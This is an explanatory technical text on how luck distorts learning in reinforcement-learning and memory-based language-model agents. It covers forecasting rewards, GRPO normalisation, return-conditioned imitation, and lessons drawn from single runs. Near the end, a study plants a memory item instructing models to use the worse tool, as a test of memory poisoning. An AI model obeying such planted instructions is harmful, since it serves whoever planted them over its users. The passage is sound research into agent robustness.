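Forecasting is a good test of all this because the world supplies the results and the forecaster has no influence over them. Let q be the probability of an event given what the forecaster could know, p the forecast, and Y the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (p − Y)², as in the earlier die example. Its expected value is

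E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty from the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) is the penalty from luck. The luck term does not depend on p, so the best forecast is p = q. In the die example, luck adds 0.139 to the average penalty for both forecasts, and the error of calling a six impossible adds another 0.028.

The luck term is usually much larger than the error, so it takes many questions to detect forecasting skill. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening. One always says 60% and the other always says 50%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.01. Detecting that difference by the same standard as before would take about 785 resolved questions, or over 3,100 if the error were five percentage points instead of ten.

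Levy compared the two kinds of label on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He trained a small model on either the answer itself, a coin flip with that percentage chance of landing heads, or only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model trained on the true answers was right about 75% of the time and the one trained on format alone about 67.5%. The models trained on coin flips averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful, but the gap between coin flips and format alone is only one standard deviation, so the safer reading is that 512 coin flips taught the model nothing useful. When he trained models on real questions that had already resolved, they came to answer 50% to everything.

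Levy had more success using prediction-market prices as labels. A price is an estimate of q, so it removes most of the luck, but the model also learns any errors in the price. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that he had also divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which he now thinks weakened the outcome-based results. His experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of luck.

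### Training on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had more data and a better way of processing the rewards. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned, stated a probability, and received the negative of its Brier score as its reward. In further runs, they added 100,000 software-generated questions. They tested the models on 1,265 market questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

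Their best result came from ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. They combined seven forecasts from the trained model for each question. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
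| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market, and the improvement over the original model is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over o1 is 0.011, which is less certain. Combining forecasts probably explains little of the gain, since the GRPO model did almost as well without it.

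Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every test question, on whichever side the model thought the market had underpriced. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts made $52 on $433 staked, while those based on o1's made $39. If the bets were independent, the standard deviation of the total due to luck would be at most $18, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole profit, but it may explain the $13 lead over o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, and betting against the market when it was confident did no better than chance.

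Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, got a larger improvement from fewer questions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that software had written from news articles. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 automatically written questions. A model seven times its size scored 0.211 and 0.226. Another language model judged how each event had turned out. *Future-as-Label* notes that the judge's mistakes add noise but cannot reward forecasts tailored to the judge, because the judge never sees the forecasts. However, the mistakes would average out only if they were equally likely in both directions. If the judge missed events that got little press, the forecaster would learn to give such events lower probabilities.

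All of these models trained on events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening the system selected 500 questions about the next day. The models searched the web and made forecasts, and the system stored every rollout. The following evening it looked up the answers, filled in the rewards and updated the models. After eight days all three had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past questions.

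A forecaster that does its own research can fail by missing evidence or by misjudging the evidence it has. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding the final forecast penalises both failures. If q is the right forecast given everything published by that date, and q′ is the right forecast given what the forecaster actually read, then the expected loss beyond what chance accounts for is the gap between q and q′ plus the gap between q′ and the actual forecast p. After training, the model's score (lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores run higher than the ones above because they sum the squared errors over all possible answers.

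To see where the gain came from, they gave other models the articles that the model had found before training and those it had found after. All of these models forecast better from the later set, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held fixed, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. This may explain how a few thousand noisy results can be enough for training. Calibration matters for every question, so every result provides some information about it, but far fewer results help a model learn where to look for news about, say, a particular election.

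### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless because it changes only the size of the update. Bereket and Leskovec show that on average the result is the true advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation can change what the model learns, because in forecasting the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out.

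Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half the forecasts in a group say 80% and half say 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so the 90% forecasts beat the group's mean by 0.015. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.81, so the 90% forecasts are worse than the mean by 0.085. Their average advantage is 0.8 × 0.015 − 0.2 × 0.085 = −0.005, so training correctly discourages overconfidence. But if the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.015 in the first case and 0.085 in the second, the 90% forecasts get +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not, for an average of +0.6. Training then encourages overconfidence, because the division makes the penalty for being confidently wrong the same size as the reward for being confidently right.

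Bereket and Leskovec found this effect in two experiments. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, ordinary GRPO drove every forecast to the highest or lowest probability available, and the calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then used data from real experiments to train a language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely changed in either case, since forecasts of 99% and 70% both count as "yes", so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

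On the market questions, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the forecasts from ordinary GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. The share was 7.9% without the division, but that version sometimes switched into Chinese or wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced by adding penalties. For questions with several possible answers, Ye and colleagues show that the division amounts to training towards the wrong probabilities, with each answer's true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that answer is correct. In principle this can make forecasts too cautious or too bold, and in their runs it made them too bold.

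### Events whose results are already known

Luck averages out over fresh draws, but if a model trains on the same event twice, the luck is the same both times, and the best forecast for an event it remembers is 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, and report that further passes led to severe overfitting. Reuse does not always do this much harm. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over their gene data, and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated on genes they had not seen. They chose which version of each model to keep by checking it against separate data, which guards against memorising.

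A model may also already know a result, either from its original training data or because a search tool returns an article written after the event. *Future-as-Label* used only events that resolved after its model's original training data ended. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) made its questions from past news and gave the model a fixed offline collection of articles instead of the live web. If an answer leaks, training rewards the model for finding it, which does not help it predict events that have not happened yet.

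The choice of questions can leak the result too. Suppose a researcher in June collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen by December?". Only those where the event has already happened have resolved, so the answer is always yes. Luck does not average out to zero in such a sample, however large it is. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

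### Shocks that many results share

The sample sizes above assume independent results. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, then n results contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand trades made in the same week are equivalent to about ten independent ones. More trades in that week would add almost nothing, because the same market movements would affect them all. Sun and colleagues' Trade-R1 removes part of this shared luck by subtracting the market index from each return, but the effect of a shock to one industry would remain.

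A larger group of rollouts does not average out chance that all the rollouts share. If 32 rollouts face independent tool faults, they sample luck 32 times, but if they all forecast the same election, they sample it only once. Adding rollouts then gives a better comparison of the forecasts against that one result, but no more information about how likely the result was. Shared luck does less harm when it helps or hurts every action equally, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes it, than when it determines which action does better. *Look Back* (2026) tests this distinction in a small simulation.

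Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks by asking for a forecast of each event on several dates. All forecasts of an event share a single result, so chance averages out over 1,028 results, not 3,965. The researchers account for this in their evaluation by resampling whole events when they calculate confidence intervals. Training on several dates per event still improved the score, from 0.668 with one date to 0.626 (lower is better), and the improvement was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The available evidence differed by date, so the extra dates gave the model more practice at weighing it.

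### Rare disasters

An expected value can depend heavily on events that a learner almost never sees. For example, an action that gains 1 point in 999 out of 1,000 runs and loses 2,000 points in the other loses about 1 point per run on average, so doing nothing is better. The expected update is correct, because the rare loss produces a very large correction. But a learner that tries the action 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the loss, and in that case every result makes the action more likely.

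Engineers often limit the size of rewards or updates to keep training stable, but these limits weaken the correction when it does come. A forecast can lose at most 1 under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls something impossible loses an infinite amount if it happens. Levy therefore capped the logarithmic loss at 5. Under that cap, a model that estimates a half-percent chance of an event scores slightly better on average by reporting zero.

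A very large penalty for one run can also distort the training signal for the other runs in its group. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained a model to buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler, with profit as the reward. A run that ended in a technical error counted as a loss of up to $65,000. One such run lowered its group's average so far that the runs that finished received large positive advantages, even when they had made over $3,000 less than a reference run from the same starting point. Under this reward, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%.

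They switched to a reward of 1 for beating the reference run's profit and 0 otherwise, and 94% of runs then finished. This reward is more stable, but it changes the goal to beating the reference as often as possible, and it doesn't penalize a ruinous loss more than a small one. Large losses still became rarer in this case. On a business the model had not trained on, it lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 simulated quarters, compared with three of 12 before training.

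### Results that arrive too late

Averaging can only include results that arrive in time. In Han and colleagues' daily system, about 36% of questions over five measured days had no answer available the next evening, and the system discarded them. This wastes data and could also introduce a bias. If a company postpones a launch, the answer to "Will it launch tomorrow?" is no, but the source may not publish anything the system can use. Discarding such cases would teach the model that launches happen on schedule more often than they do. A system that checks every answer after one day also cannot learn about events that take months.

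When an action has both quick and slow effects, scoring it too early leaves out the slow ones. The wholesaler simulation of Bansal and colleagues lasts 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short eventually reduce their orders by two thirds. A score taken after one week would include the money saved by buying less stock but not the lost orders. This would bias the score in favour of buying too little, and averaging over more one-week runs would not remove the bias. To prevent the same bias at the end of the 90 days, the simulation deducts an estimate of the sales that will be lost over the next 28 days because of past shortfalls.

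The agent's own choices can also hide evidence of its mistakes. If a shelf is empty, nobody records the customers who would have bought something, so an agent that orders too little sees sales figures that seem to justify its order.

Only three of the 16 leading models tested on the simulation earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. A closer study of nine of the models covered the 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. The models connected falling orders to their own incomplete deliveries in 21.4% of those quarters, and in 3.7% they both made the connection and protected all their customers within three days.

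Training made a smaller model more consistent. It withdrew protection from customers once per quarter on average, down from 5.8 times. Its average profit was $1,489 higher than before training, with a standard error of $1,133. Each quarter takes 90 simulated days of decisions and produces only one profit figure, so the researchers had just 12 quarters per model to judge whether the gain was luck.

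## Learners that copy successful runs and draw lessons from single results

A policy-gradient method learns from failures as well as successes, and good and bad luck cancel out over many runs. Many other systems learn by selection. Some imitate only the runs that turned out well, while others write down a lesson after one run and consult it before the next. Whether selection favours good decisions or lucky ones depends on which results the system keeps and how much it concludes from each.

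### Imitating every success

In the simplest version, engineers run the current policy many times, keep the successful runs and train the policy to predict the actions in them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls this success conditioning. Language-model developers use it widely, for example when they train a model on its own correct answers.

Some of the successes are lucky. In the two-tool example, 200 runs produce 85 successes with the better tool and 60 with the worse one. A policy that imitates all 145 will pick the better tool 85/145 of the time, or about 59%. In general, the new probability of an action is

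π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the action's success rate and V(s) is the policy's average success rate. The worse tool's lucky successes do get copied, but there are fewer of them, so its share shrinks. A second round of fresh runs raises the better tool's share to 67%. Each round multiplies the odds of picking it by 0.85/0.60, or about 1.42.

Progress is much slower when the options are close. Russo's example has two options that succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time.

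| Rounds of imitation | Share of the better option (85% against 60%) | Share of the better option (50.5% against 49.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 55% |

Russo proves that one round raises the success rate, relative to its old value, by at least the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (the coefficient is their standard deviation divided by their mean). For the two tools this is (0.125/0.725)², or 3%, which takes the success rate from 72.5% to 74.7%. A round never lowers the success rate, so when the method fails, it is because the policy hardly changes. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

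Both proofs assume that the learner has enough runs to measure the success rates exactly. With only five runs per tool, the worse tool will have more successes than the better one about 10% of the time, and imitation will then shift the policy toward the worse tool.

Training on successful runs is closely related to policy-gradient learning. Russo shows that if engineers take one small training step on the successes and then collect fresh runs, the average update is in exactly the policy-gradient direction. The methods diverge when engineers train for longer on the same batch, which they often do because collecting runs takes a lot of resources.

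A learner that has only old recordings can't do further rounds, so it may never overcome the habits of whoever made them. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tests a case like this. Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the recorded runs, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and appears in 90%. Successes with each option then make up 9% of all runs, so a learner that imitates the successes picks each option half the time. That beats the recorded behaviour's 18% success rate but is far worse than always picking the good option. With fresh runs, another round of imitation would have raised the good option's share to 90%.

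In tasks with several steps, selecting successful runs also selects lucky circumstances. An agent trained on these runs sees mostly situations in which the tools worked and the market rose. It can copy the actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

Selection can make a policy worse when one policy learns several tasks. Some methods relabel a run that missed its goal as a success at whatever it did reach. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that these methods first average the behaviour for all the tasks, then favour the actions that suit each one. In their two-task example, the averaging lowers the reward more than the selection raises it, for a net fall of 13%.

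### Imitating only the highest returns

When results are more than success or failure, someone has to decide which ones count as good. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 1. An untrained policy picks each option 100 times in 200 runs and gets a hundred 5s, ten 10s and ninety 0s, for an average of 3. What it learns depends on the rule for choosing runs:

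| Runs the learner imitates | Share of the sure 5 afterwards | New average return |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, weighted by their return | 83% | 4.3 |
| Runs that returned more than 0 | 91% | 4.6 |
| Runs that returned 10 | 0% | 1 |

Every run that reached 10 took the gamble, so a learner that imitates only the best 5% of runs will always gamble. More data would not change this, because the sure option never yields 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this learner's behavior as choosing actions whose results have a high upper tail rather than a high expected value.

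A demanding threshold sometimes helps. In the table, counting every positive return as a success works slightly better than weighting runs by their return. Russo gives a larger example with 100 options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. If a run must beat 0.8 to count as a success, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. This contrast is sharper than the one between their average rewards, so the policy improves faster. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so the learner moves towards the volatile options and its average reward falls.

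### Sequence models given a target return

The same problem affected a popular family of methods that appeared around 2019 to 2021. The best known, the Decision Transformer, learns from recorded runs to predict the next action from the events so far and the total reward collected in the rest of the run. To use it, an engineer enters a high target return, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded such a return. The method does not estimate expected rewards. It did well on the standard benchmarks of the time, but most of them involved little or no chance, so repeating the actions from a good run would usually produce another good run.

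In 2022 several groups worked out what happens when results do depend on chance. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the learned policy as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the target return and β is the policy that produced the recordings. This is the success-conditioning formula with "the run returned exactly g" in place of "the run succeeded". They prove that the policy is close to optimal if the environment is nearly deterministic, the recordings contain enough runs with the target return, and the engineer picks the right target. Lowering the target sometimes helps: a target of 5 in the gambling example would produce the sure option. But in a case like Yang and colleagues' recordings, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and no choice of target produces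 the best policy.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a model fails even with the right target. An agent chooses among three actions. One always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the recordings contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that returned exactly 1 came from the losing gamble. A model given a target of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

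They prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal says nothing extra about how the environment behaved. A return of 10 in the gambling example fails this test, because it reveals that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, replaces returns with a quantity that passes, in three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Training rewards it when the cluster label helps predict the agent's actions and penalises it when the label helps predict what the environment does next.
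2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the cluster's average return.

For the choice between a sure 5 and a gamble, ESPER would ideally put all the gambles in one cluster, with an average of 1, and all the sure choices in another, with an average of 5. A high target would then lead it to choose the sure option.

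Paster and colleagues tested this on their gambling problem, Connect Four and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. They compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates expected rewards. The Connect Four opponent ignored the rightmost column 20% of the time, so a player who kept dropping pieces there sometimes won. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

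| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs, each scored at its best target. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is only 0.2 in the paper's text, but ESPER is well ahead on either figure. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts when the problem is the target rather than a shortage of data. ESPER's weaknesses are that it has to learn to predict the environment and that its clusters can vary from one training run to the next.

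Yang and colleagues took a similar approach and named it after the Stoic distinction between what we can and cannot control. Their example is a choice between a certain reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. In their method, a network compresses the rest of each recorded run into a summary z, and the policy learns to act given z. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions but none about luck, so z must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next situation, given the history and the current action. To act, the agent samples many summaries, estimates the expected return of each and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that if training is perfect, the policy earns the estimated return on average.

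Dichotomy of Control criticises ESPER for ignoring chance in the rewards and for treating two different behaviours as one when their average returns match. On the recordings in which the good option was rare, its method came close to the best possible score from 1,000 samples, while imitating successes left the learner indifferent between the options. The method was also tested on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. The Decision Transformer did about as well when the recorded player was fairly competent. When 70% of the recorded moves were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than copying every run, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. On simulated robots with noisy movements, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, but so did a simpler method that compresses the future without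 removing luck, so the robot results are weaker evidence that removing luck caused the improvement.

### From target returns to estimated advantages

Later work questioned the value of target returns even when results depend little on chance. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the Decision Transformer with a small network trained to imitate all but the low-scoring runs. On robot tasks with rare rewards, the simpler method did as well or better.

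In games against an opponent, a high return may only show that the opponent played badly. One earlier method addressed this by training the model on the return it could expect against the strongest opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this estimate is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

Some newer robot systems still give the model a target, but the target is decision quality. *π∗0.6* (2025) introduces a robot-control model trained with a method called RECAP. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP first learns from recorded runs to estimate expected results, then uses those estimates to calculate each action's advantage. The policy learns to imitate each recorded action given a label that marks its advantage as high or low, and engineers set the label to "high" when they use the robot. *Learning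 from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses RECAP as a baseline in a study of 96 robots, gives the high label to actions above the 70th percentile.

In the gambling example, a label based on accurate advantages would mark the sure 5 as high and the gamble as low, even on runs where the gamble paid off. But these labels require estimating expected rewards, which the Decision Transformer was meant to avoid, and any luck left in the estimates will affect the labels.

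### Lessons from a single run

Some language-model agents learn without changes to their networks. After each run, the model writes a lesson, and software adds the lesson to the model's input before later runs. ReasoningBank, one such system, uses separate instructions for writing lessons after successes and after failures. A lesson written after one unlucky failure can completely change the agent's next decision, whereas a policy-gradient update after such a failure is small and can be offset by later runs.

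Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often this happens. He generated 256 synthetic worlds. Each had a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log showed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, and both cost the same to use.

For each world, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of a previous run, combining the agent's choice of the better or worse tool with either success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from each version using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was either a lesson or a control, such as an irrelevant fact about the task.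 Nakayashiki published his analysis plan before the experiment and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

One more failure should make almost no difference to a reader of the log. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 (60.4%), so a further failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 83.8%. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models named the worse one in 0.4% of cases when their memory held an irrelevant note, and in 11.6% when it held a lesson written from that failure. With a lesson written from a success of the better tool, they named the worse one in 0.4% of cases.

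The failure lesson had this effect only when the previous run was reported as a failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson named the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The harm from choosing the worse tool depends on how much the tools' success rates differ. If they differ by 25 percentage points, as in the two-tool example, choosing the worse tool 11 points more often lowers the success rate of the next run by about 3 points.

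Some of these choices were not clear mistakes. In the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson raised use of the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, where the log lacked this statement, the increase was 18.1 points. (Both figures exclude the effect of the reported failure alone.) Without the statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken. But the lesson added no evidence for this beyond the log and the reported result.

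A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Models named the worse tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. On Nakayashiki's main measure, the effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5). He suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong. After a success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for picking the better tool but none for picking the worse one.

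### Differences between models, and two remedies

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of next runs in which each model named the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

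| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson from single instruction | Lesson with decision-quality note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
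| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The single instruction clearly helped five of the six most affected models, and the decision-quality note helped three. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction both used shared wording and added the option to change nothing, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

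The lessons suggest how the error arises. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool if the first one fails. This is sensible advice within a run, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment does not show whether the error comes from how lessons are written or how they are read.

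Models that ignored bad instructions could still be misled by bad lessons. Nakayashiki also planted a memory item with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool first. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, yet lessons from chance failures misled both models in more than 10% of cases. A security test that used only planted instructions would have missed this problem.

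The study covers one lesson, read once, in an artificial choice between two tools, so it does not show how often real agents make this mistake or what happens as lessons accumulate. It also gave the models the full log, which many real agents lack. Every model that read a failure lesson after a failure also saw that failure reported separately, so some of the harm may come from the repetition rather than the advice.

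Nakayashiki tested the remedies only on failures that were due to chance. When a tool is permanently broken, a model should switch to another, but an instruction that makes the model slower to blame the tool might also make it slower to notice that the tool is broken.

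## Separating luck from skill in a result

Imitating successful runs and writing lessons from single runs both give the agent full credit or blame for a result. Engineers can instead reward the agent for its result minus an estimate of the part it did not cause. The simplest estimate is the average result in that situation. Other methods estimate how lucky a run was, or replay it with the same chance events and a different action.

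### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the directions in which the different actions would push the policy average out to zero:

E[∇log π(a | s)] = Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

Multiplying these directions by the same baseline b still gives an average of zero, but the baseline changes the variance of the updates. In the two-tool example, a learner without a baseline gets an update of +0.5 when the better tool succeeds, −0.5 when the worse tool succeeds and nothing after a failure. The average is +0.0625, as before, and the standard deviation is 0.42. A baseline of 0.725 cuts the standard deviation to 0.21, so the learner needs about a quarter as many runs.

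Engineers usually take the baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the return from the current situation, or from the mean reward of a group of rollouts, as in GRPO. Both remove the luck of drawing an easy or a hard task. If the policy solves one task 95% of the time and another 10%, a success scores 0.05 above the baseline on the first and 0.90 above it on the second. Neither baseline removes luck specific to one run, such as a tool crash, because a value model uses only information available to the agent when it acted, and a group mean averages over the separate luck of each rollout.

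### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024) begin *Skill or Luck?* with an example in which two people buy lottery tickets, each picking their favourite numbers, and one wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected value, so the difference in their results is entirely due to luck. Pan and Schölkopf extend this reasoning to tasks with many steps.

Let V(s) be the return that the policy can expect from situation s onwards, and let r_t be the reward at step t. Leaving out discounting, the advantage of the action at step t is

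A_t = r_t + E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_t)

The expectation covers every situation that might come next. Only one of them does, and the surprise is the difference between its value and the expected one:

B_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t]

Adding the two lines gives A_t + B_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). When we add this up over a whole episode, every V cancels except the first, because nothing remains to be earned after the end. With G for the total return, the result is

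G = V(s_0) + Σ A_t + Σ B_t

The return is the sum of the starting value, the agent's advantages (skill) and the surprises (luck). Pan and Schölkopf attribute the surprises to a second player, nature, which chooses the next situation, so B_t is nature's advantage. If the reward itself is random, its deviation from the expected reward also counts as luck.

For example, let the two-tool agent make up to two calls. It picks its first tool at random. After a failure, it either tries the same tool again, which works half the time, or switches to the other tool, and it does each half the time. Its chance of success is 0.901 at the start, 0.55 after the better tool has failed and 0.675 after the worse tool has failed. Here are two episodes that both end in success:

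| | Worse tool fails, agent switches | Better tool fails, agent retries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| First choice of tool (skill) | −0.031 | +0.031 |
| First call fails (luck) | −0.195 | −0.382 |
| Second decision (skill) | +0.175 | −0.050 |
| Second call succeeds (luck) | +0.150 | +0.500 |
| Return | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary outcome feedback treats the two episodes alike and reinforces all four decisions. The decomposition gives the first agent +0.144 for skill and −0.045 for luck. The second agent gets −0.019 for skill and +0.118 for luck, because it retried a tool when switching was the better bet and the retry happened to work.

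"Skill" here means doing better than the policy usually does. A policy's advantages average zero over many of its own runs, however good or bad it is, so an expert who plays as usual shows no skill in this sense. To compare two agents, an evaluator has to measure both against the same reference policy.

The split is also only as accurate as the value estimates behind it. The V terms cancel, so the parts add up to the return even when the estimates are badly wrong. If we thought the better tool worked 95% of the time, the first agent's switch would get a credit of +0.225 instead of +0.175, its final success would count as less lucky, and the total would still be 1.

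Pan and Schölkopf estimate all three parts together by choosing values, advantages and surprises that add up to the observed returns. They require the advantages to average zero over the policy's actions and the surprises to average zero over the possible next situations. Without the second requirement, a network could fit the returns by counting every result as luck. Imposing it requires the probability of each next situation, so they train another network to model the environment, which adds computation and settings to tune.

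The method was tested on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 training runs per game. In the games without chance, leaving out the luck term made no difference. In the games with chance, the learner that estimated both the skill and luck terms scored highest, followed by one without the luck term and then one with neither.

### Baselines that use hindsight

A baseline can also include facts that the agent learned only afterwards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Before the game Alice would have put her team's chances at 50%, so with an ordinary baseline the win reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. A baseline that includes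 Megan's ability is close to the actual result, because a team with Megan was likely to win, so Alice's mistakes earn almost no credit.

Suppose that, after each run in the one-call version of the two-tool example, a status page shows which tools were working. If the tools fail independently, the learner can use as its baseline the average reward that its policy would have earned with those tools working:

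| Tools working | Share of runs | Baseline | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 51% | 1 | 0 |
| Only the better one | 34% | 0.5 | +0.25 |
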